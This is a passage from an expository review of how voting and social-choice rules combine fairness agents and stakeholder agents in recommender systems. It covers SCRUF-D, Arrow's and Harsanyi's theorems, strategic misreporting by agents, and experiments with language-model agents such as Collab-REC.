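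The result doesn't depend on the last condition holding exactly. Nascimento (2025) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that a group's utility stays close to a weighted sum if the group departs only slightly from conditions of this kind.

The other premises are less certain to hold in SCRUF-D. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), which applies the theorem to machine-learning objectives, notes that everyone must use the same probabilities. The current agents easily meet this condition because they calculate from a shared record and make no forecasts. The condition could fail if each agent separately predicted which loans lenders would accept.

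The assumption that the group follows expected utility is harder to accept when the goal is fairness. Suppose two loans have equal claims to one slot. Many people would consider a coin toss fairer than choosing either loan outright, but a group that follows expected utility can't prefer the toss to both alternatives. Least Fair similarly conflicts with addition because it aims to raise the lowest score. Giving the slot to either loan leaves the other with no chance, while the toss raises the lowest chance to 50%. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies the same goal in reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. A single reward can represent the goal if one score is always the lowest, because the other scores then never matter.

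Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't provide the weights. Doubling an agent's scores and halving its weight gives the same sum, so somebody has to decide how much a point from one agent counts relative to a point from another.

SCRUF-D's changing weights don't fit the theorem. Under Weighted allocation, the low-funding agent gains weight when the large-loan agent meets its target. The system then gives up more accuracy to promote a loan from a low-funded country, even though nothing about those countries has changed. This couldn't happen in a sum with fixed weights where each agent's utility depended only on its own fairness score.

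Harsanyi's theorem therefore can't justify Rescoring, though this doesn't make Rescoring a bad rule. Some economists doubt that the theorem justifies much. Amartya Sen considered it hardly relevant to social ethics, according to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that even people who accept a weighted sum as the ideal may often do better with other rules in practice.

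### What rankings alone allow

Kenneth Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so he asked what a group could do with rankings alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, he wanted a rule that would

- accept any combination of rankings,
- always produce a ranking, never a cycle,
- put one item above another if every voter does,
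- order two items using only the voters' preferences between those two, and
- not follow the same voter's preferences every time.

Arrow proved that no rule can do all this when there are three or more items.

The theorem applies to Borda, Copeland and Ranked Pairs, which use only rankings. Limiting which rankings can occur is one way to avoid its result. For example, majorities don't cycle if all voters place the options along the same line and like them less the further they are from their favorite. But Aird and colleagues warn that fairness agents won't have preferences like this, since a gender agent ranks women's loans highly wherever they come from. The earlier example with three loans and two agents produced a cycle.

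When one voter has more than half the weight and ranks every item without ties, Copeland and Ranked Pairs follow that voter on every pair of items. They then meet the first four conditions but violate the fifth, non-dictatorship, because that voter is what Arrow calls a dictator. When the allocation rule picks a single agent, adjusting λ only determines whether the agent or the recommender is the dictator.

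Another way around the theorem is to use more information than rankings contain. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider this the most promising route. Rescoring does this, but it assumes that the recommender's scores and the agents' boosts are on comparable scales. The order of two loans then depends only on the scores of those two. Rescaling every list so that the best loan gets 1 and the worst gets 0 can remove this benefit. Adding a very poor match would then squeeze the other loans' scores together, and a boost that was too small before might be enough to change their order.

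### Which properties each rule has

The table shows four properties that theorists use to compare voting rules, with majorities counted by weight:

| Property | Rescoring | Borda | Copeland | Ranked Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If every voter prefers one item to another, it ranks higher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An item that beats every other item in pairs comes first | No | No | Yes | Yes |
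| Other items cannot affect the order of two items | Yes | No | No | No |
| Copies of an item cannot change the outcome for the rest | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A voting rule is anonymous if swapping two voters' ballots never changes the result. None of the rules is anonymous as SCRUF-D uses it, because the recommender has a special role, as Aird and colleagues acknowledge. Losing anonymity has a limited effect on the other properties. Because Aird and colleagues implement weighted Copeland by multiplying ballots, proofs about a majority of ballots still apply to a majority of the weight. But a majority has authority in an election because each person has one vote, and in SCRUF-D the designer can create a majority by changing λ.

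The second property, called Condorcet consistency, separates the pairwise rules from Borda. Suppose the recommender has 60% of the weight and ranks four loans A, B, C, D. An agent with the other 40% casts a cascaded ballot. These are the Borda scores:

| Loan | Agent protects only B | Agent protects B and D |
|---|---|---|
| A | **2.6** | 2.2 |
| B | 2.4 | **2.4** |
| C | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| D | 0 | 0.8 |

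In both cases, A beats every other loan with 60% of the weight, so Copeland and Ranked Pairs put it first. But Borda puts B first when the agent also protects D.

Neither voter has changed how it ranks A against B, so the result also violates Arrow's fourth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Arrow impossibility theorem* describes the condition as preventing this kind of reversal. If D reached full funding and left the site, A would return to first place. An engineer who lengthened the recommender's list of candidates could also accidentally increase the agents' influence, because the extra protected loans would push unprotected ones further down the agents' ballots.

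Ranked Pairs can have the same problem when there is a cycle. In the earlier three-loan example, it ranked loan A above loan C, but without loan B, C would beat A by 5 to 4.

Copies of an item are a special case. Suppose D is a near-copy of B, and both voters rank it just below B. Under Borda, A leads B by 1.6 to 1.4 before D is added, but B leads by 2.4 to 2.2 afterward. A lending partner could therefore help a protected loan by posting a second one like it. Baumeister and colleagues mention this manipulation, called cloning, as a weakness of Borda. Ranked Pairs resists it and would keep A first.

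### Duplicate agents

A voting rule that protects against copies of a loan does not necessarily protect against copies of an agent. Suppose the low-funding and large-loan agents have equal shortfalls and equal compatibility with a lender. Weighted allocation gives each half the agents' weight. If someone replaces the low-funding agent with two identical agents, each of the three gets a third, so low-funded countries now have two-thirds of the weight. Under Lottery, they have a two-thirds chance of getting the visit. Because λ is fixed, the recommender keeps its weight, and all the extra weight comes from large loans.

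The changing weights partly correct this. As low-funded countries get more visits, their shortfall shrinks and the large-loan agent's grows. Suppose each concern would need every visit to meet its target, so that its fairness score equals its share of visits. With equal compatibility, the duplicated concern's share settles at about 59%, compared with 50% without the duplicate. If there are enough visits for both concerns to meet their targets, duplication mainly affects which one does so first.

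Least Fair avoids the problem except in a tie. If two copies of an agent have the lowest score, together they receive the one visit that a single agent would receive.

Duplication can happen without bad intentions. Kiva, for example, might use both of the geographic agents described earlier but only one agent for large loans. Agents for overlapping groups, such as low-funded countries and low-funded sectors, can have a similar but weaker effect.

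An organization could first set a weight for each broad concern and then divide that weight among the concern's agents. If a concern had half the total weight, two identical agents representing it would get a quarter each. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a separate concern, but that decision would be explicit.

### Agents on the same team

Aird and colleagues set aside collusion and false reports because the agents are all "on the same team". This is reasonable when a few engineers with the same employer write all the agents. It is less reasonable if departments with different goals write their own agents, and even less so if outside groups do.

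An agent could gain influence simply by under-reporting its fairness score. Suppose two agents both have a true score of 0.6 and are equally compatible with the lender. One reports honestly and the other does not:

| False report | Dishonest agent's weight under Weighted | Under Least Fair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 100% |
| 0 | 71% | 100% |

Under Least Fair, an agent can gain from even a tiny lie. Weighted and Lottery are vulnerable too, especially once the honest agents have met their targets. If the honest agents all report 1, a dishonest agent that reports 0.99 gets all the weight allotted to agents. If every agent reports 0, none gains an advantage, but the reports no longer show which concern needs help. An agent could also exaggerate its compatibility.

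Dishonest ballots can also work. In the four-loan example, B loses to A under Borda by 2.6 to 2.4. If the agent that protects only B moves A to the bottom of its ballot, A drops to 1.8 and B comes first. This wouldn't work under Copeland or Ranked Pairs, because the recommender has 60% of the weight. Under Rescoring, an agent that chose its own scores could give its loans a huge boost, so the organization would need to set δ or cap it.

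The organization could prevent false fairness scores by calculating them itself from its record of every list. But the people who design an agent could honestly get the same result as a false score by asking for a higher target. Compatibility is harder to check because it involves a judgment about what a lender might accept.

Rivals may exploit such openings, so designers have to plan for it. Baumeister and colleagues cite a method that the US National Science Foundation adopted for allocating telescope time, which turned out to be open to strategic manipulation. SCRUF-D's designers haven't tested their rules against strategic agents, so the published results apply only to honest ones.

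### Guarantees for the whole process

The properties in the table apply to a single vote. SCRUF-D holds a long series of votes, and the result of each affects who takes part in the next. Aird and colleagues note that most voting rules are designed for one-off decisions, and they leave the question of what the whole system can guarantee to future research.

Even if the vote at each visit is Pareto optimal, the combined result across visits may not be. Suppose one lender likes large loans and another likes African loans, but the lottery assigns each lender the agent that would suit the other. Each list is then worth 0.10 less to its lender. Each vote is Pareto optimal because no other list would be better for both the lender and the agent. But if the agents had swapped lenders, they would have received the same exposure and each list would have lost only 0.02 in value, so the two lists together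 are not Pareto optimal. Compatibility makes such a mismatch less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The definitions give a few modest guarantees. Under Lottery, for example, every agent that is below its target and has some compatibility with the lender has a chance of acting. But nobody has proved that the agents will meet their targets whenever that is possible, or that each will get a minimum share of influence. Such a proof would need conditions on λ as well as on the allocation rule, because if the recommender has more than half the weight under Copeland or Ranked Pairs, an agent could act at every visit and still have almost no effect on the recommendations.

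Forster and colleagues cite formal guarantees as an advantage of social choice over having a language model mediate between agents. Those guarantees apply to a single vote, but not to the series of votes. The guarantees of optimization methods are also limited. Xu and colleagues prove that an idealized market for users' attention reaches a Pareto optimal result, but acknowledge that ManifoldRank only approximates this theory.

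In the 2023 study, Aird and colleagues describe earlier work on voting over time, in which a fixed group repeatedly chooses one item to share. Some of these methods aim for fairness over the whole series. They distinguish this work from SCRUF-D because SCRUF-D gives each lender a personal list. The two settings may be more similar than this suggests, because every list counts toward every fairness agent's score, so the agents share the results. Only the recommender's preferences change completely from one visit to the next. A theorist looking for a long-run guarantee could start by treating the agents as the fixed group and each new lender as a limit on what they can choose.

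## Language-model agents as stakeholder representatives

The health agent described earlier checks a loan's sector, so it always gives the same loan the same score. Some researchers now build stakeholders' agents from large language models instead. An engineer writes a prompt that gives the model a role, an objective and perhaps some ranking rules, and the model returns a list of items, often with reasons.

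A language-model agent can work from ordinary text. If a Kiva lender writes, "I'd like to help someone rebuild after a flood," an agent representing low-funded countries could propose borrowers whose stories mention flood damage. A function that only checks each loan's country could not do this.

The drawback is that a prompt doesn't fully determine the agent's preferences. The model may rank the same loans differently on a second run or after a small change to the prompt's wording. Forster and colleagues cite research in which giving a model the role of a fair recommender worked better than adding fairness instructions to the request. An auditor can read the health agent's rule in one line of code, but has to test a language-model agent on many inputs to learn what it favors.

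### Voting on lists from language models

Forster and colleagues propose a conceptual framework in which the voting agents represent stakeholders rather than fairness concerns. Users, providers and third parties, such as residents of a tourist town, each get at least one agent. Every agent submits a ranked list, and a voting rule combines the lists. The paper reports no experiment, but the researchers plan to compare Borda, Copeland, Ranked Pairs and variants of the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the agents' lists on the fewest pairs of items.

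The framework borrows SCRUF-D's idea of choosing which agents act, but changes the condition. The system would call an agent when the agent suits the user's request or when its fairness score is below a threshold. Under SCRUF-D's Lottery, an agent that has met its target never acts. Here, an agent with a high score could still act when a rare compatible user appears. But Forster and colleagues also say the system may skip agents that have consistently met their targets, so a designer would have to decide which rule takes priority.

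Not every agent in the framework has to be a language model. A simple filter could handle a provider's share of exposure, for example. This seems sensible, because a language model adds cost and variation to a task that only requires counting.

*From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (July 2026) has a similar design for job recommendations. It proposes three agents:

- The Candidate agent ranks jobs by the person's skills and preferences.
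- The Company agent ranks matches by how well the person fits the role.
- The Regulator agent promotes matches for groups at risk of discrimination, but only among jobs that suit the candidate.

Each agent could be a language model, a conventional recommender or a fixed re-ranker. This framework is also conceptual, with no data or results, and it does not specify the voting rule or the agents' weights.

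Much of the paper is about the step before the vote, in which a chatbot interviews the candidate and turns the answers into a list of skills. If it misses skills that a cautious speaker mentions only briefly, all three agents work from the same faulty profile, and no voting rule can correct it. One proposed test swaps the gendered words in an interview transcript and checks whether the chatbot still extracts the same skills. Serious errors block the profile until someone fixes them, while less serious patterns help set the Regulator agent's fairness thresholds.

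After the vote, the system runs another check. If a fairness measure crosses a critical threshold, the system tries other weights or voting rules before it releases the list. This gives fairness concerns something close to the veto that SCRUF-D lacks. It also weakens one of the arguments for voting, because a system that switches from Copeland to Borda when the result fails the check is following a new rule that may have neither rule's properties. For example, a job that beats every other job in pairwise comparisons would come first under Copeland but could lose first place under Borda.

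### Three travel agents and a moderator

Banerjee, Satish and colleagues (2025), in *Collab-REC*, did run an experiment with language-model agents. Their system recommends ten European cities from a catalogue of 200. A personalization agent follows the traveler's stated wishes, a popularity agent considers how crowded a city should be, and a sustainability agent favors walkable cities and quieter seasons. The system works in rounds:

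1. Each agent ranks ten cities.
2. A moderator checks the lists against a database and updates every city's score. The moderator is a fixed program, not a language model.
3. The moderator publishes the current top ten, a list of banned cities and feedback for each agent.
4. Each agent submits a new list that changes at most three of the current top ten.

The researchers call this negotiation, but they make clear that the agents never exchange messages. They also tell each agent in its prompt that it does not know other agents exist.

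In each round, an agent gives a city this many points:

$$\frac{r+d-h}{\text{place on the agent's list}}$$

Here $r$ is the average share of the agent's assigned filters, such as budget or month, that its cities satisfy; $d$ is the stability of its list since the last round; and $h$ is the share of its suggestions that are invalid. An agent with $r = 0.8$, $d = 0.9$ and $h = 0$ gives 1.7 points to its first choice, 0.85 to its second and 0.17 to its tenth.

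This is additive aggregation, with points that drop much more steeply than Borda's. Points also carry over between rounds, which favors early suggestions. If that agent puts a city second in each of the first three rounds, the city has 2.55 points. A better city that the agent discovers in round four and puts first starts with only 1.7.

Banning counteracts this advantage. The "aggressive" policy permanently bans a city in the current top ten if any agent leaves it off its next list, while the "majority" policy requires two agents to leave it off.

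Banerjee and colleagues tested the system on 900 synthetic travel requests with six language models, all from 2025. The main score is the average share of a traveler's filters that the recommended cities satisfy. These are the results under the aggressive policy:

| Model | One agent | Three agents, one round | Three agents, stopped early | Three agents, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.465 | 0.594 | 0.657 | 0.620 |
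| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.520 | 0.616 | 0.648 | 0.617 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.632 | 0.640 | 0.661 | 0.625 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.616 | 0.618 | 0.647 | 0.617 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.615 | 0.617 | 0.650 | 0.618 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.536 | 0.597 | 0.666 | 0.624 |

Splitting the task among three agents helped Claude, Gemini and Olmo considerably, but made almost no difference to the other three models. Part of Claude's gain may come from formatting, because the single agent failed to return a valid list for about 157 of the 900 requests. If those failures counted as zero, the single agent's average on the remaining requests was about 0.56.

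The early-stopped version ran for about four rounds and beat a single round for every model, though under the majority policy the gain was statistically significant for only two of the six. Running all ten rounds gave worse results than stopping early, probably because banned cities never return, so the pool of suitable cities keeps shrinking. Consistent with this, the loss was larger under the aggressive policy for all six models.

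Showing every traveler the same ten popular cities scored 0.676, higher than any version of the system. The agents added variety. With Claude, the share of the catalogue that appeared in at least one list rose from 66% with one agent to 81.5% with the early-stopped version, while the popular list covers 5%. (The paper gives 0.05%, but ten cities out of 200 is 5%.) With GPT-OSS, coverage fell slightly.

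The experiment lacks an important baseline. The moderator already has each traveler's filters and a database that shows which cities satisfy them. Sorting the 200 cities by the number of filters they meet would give the highest possible score without any language model. Language models would be more useful for wishes that the filters don't capture, but the main score doesn't measure those.

The experiment also provides little evidence about voting rules. Banerjee and colleagues tested one scoring formula with two banning policies, and the choice of policy changed the early-stopped scores by at most 0.014. They removed parts of the formula to see which ones mattered, but never replaced it with Borda, Copeland or another standard rule.

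The agents' roles overlap too. If a traveler says nothing about crowds, the popularity and sustainability agents both have instructions to favor less popular cities. Two of the three agents then support the same preference, much like the duplicate agents that would gain extra weight in SCRUF-D.

Speed would limit where a site could use such a system. With Gemini, four rounds took about 60 seconds and ten took 134. A Kiva lender wouldn't wait a minute for a page to load, although the delay would matter less for recommendations sent by email.

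### Mediation compared with aggregation

The travel agents explain their choices, but the moderator scores only the lists, so the explanations don't affect the result. A language-model mediator could read the explanations and use them to resolve a disagreement. *Multi-Stakeholder Alignment in LLM-Powered Collaborative AI Systems* (Uchoa et al., 2025) describes a design for a tutoring system of this kind. Students, parents and schools have agents that make recommendations based on their own written policies. A negotiation agent looks for a consensus, and audit agents monitor the system for bias.

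The same researchers then compared the two approaches in a 2026 study, *Natural-Language Mediation versus Numerical Aggregation in Multi-Stakeholder AI Governance*. According to Forster and colleagues, it showed that mediation can favor marginalized groups, while social choice aggregation tends to maximize overall utility. Their summary gives no figures for the size of the difference. The study used synthetic stakeholders, whose preferences on a five-point scale came from descriptions of invented people, so it can't show whether real students or parents would prefer the mediator's decisions.

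Forster and colleagues also point out that the study tested only one aggregation mechanism. This matters because fixed rules differ in how they treat people who are badly off. Suppose four stakeholders rate two teaching plans from 1 to 5:

| | Ratings | Sum | Product | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 5, 5, 5, 1 | **16** | 125 | 1 |
| Plan B | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 14 | **144** | **3** |

Adding up the ratings selects plan A. A mediator might choose plan B after reading why one stakeholder gave plan A a 1. But multiplying the ratings, or choosing the plan with the highest minimum rating, would also select plan B, and neither method needs a language model. If the study's single mechanism worked like a sum, the study's result may be due to a weakness of sums rather than to mediation. Including a rule designed to protect the worst-off stakeholders in the comparison would help distinguish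 these explanations.

Language models don't always protect minorities, either. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* examines their use in summarizing large public consultations, and warns that the summaries may underrepresent minority views and can depend on the order of contributions. Mediation is a different task, but it could carry the same risks because a mediator also has to condense several positions before weighing them.

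### When reasons help

Some fairness concerns are easier to state in words than as scores for individual items. For example, a language-model version of the Africa agent could say that one African loan per list is enough, and a mediator could then fill the other places based on other concerns. An engineer could get the same result by adding a rule about whole lists, but would have to anticipate the need for it.

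Language models can also consider options that nobody listed in advance. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2026) notes that combining free-form opinions can reduce organizers' power to set the agenda, because participants don't have to choose from a preset list. This benefit is smaller for a recommender than for a group drafting a statement, since the final list can contain only items in the catalogue. The paper also notes that the opaque structure of language models makes fairness hard to prove.

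Discussion between agents has its own problems. Forster and colleagues cite studies in which language-model agents conform to one another, give too much weight to the agent that speaks first, or let the more articulate agent dominate. Debates can also settle on a wrong answer. These failures are especially troubling when the agents represent stakeholders. If the low-funding agent adopts the platform agent's position, the borrowers are left unrepresented even though the agents agree.

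Secret, simultaneous ballots prevent agents from copying each other or benefiting from speaking first. Forster and colleagues would hide each agent's policies from the others, but they leave open whether agents can see each other's votes. The agents in Collab-REC don't see individual votes, but they do see the current top ten cities and have to keep at least seven of them, so their lists become more alike partly because the instructions require it. Secret ballots can't remove a bias that the agents share, which is a risk when one model plays every role, as in Collab-REC.

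### Repeating and checking a decision

A fixed voting rule always gives the same result from the same ballots, and anyone with the ballots can check the arithmetic. But language-model agents may cast different ballots from one run to the next. Suppose three agents with equal weight vote on two loans. Two usually prefer the first loan and one usually prefers the second, but each has a 10% chance of reversing its vote. The second loan then wins about 17% of the time. Asking each agent three times and using its most common answer would lower this to about 5%, if the errors are independent, but would triple the number of model calls.

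An auditor can still examine a single decision if the system saves every ballot. That record would show how the votes produced the list, but not why the model cast them. The agent's own explanation may not help much. In Collab-REC, the prompt requires the agent to state with each revised list that it avoided all banned cities, and to mark the moderator's feedback as acknowledged. An agent could do both and still suggest a banned city. The moderator catches such errors because it checks the cities themselves.

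Forster and colleagues want to explore a hybrid in which a voting rule makes the decision and a language model explains which concerns had priority and what the trade-offs were. Variation in the model's output would then not affect the result of the vote, and software could check some of the explanations against the saved votes. For example, if the model wrote that the low-funding agent had moved a loan into the top ten, the system could rerun the vote without that agent and see whether the loan dropped out.
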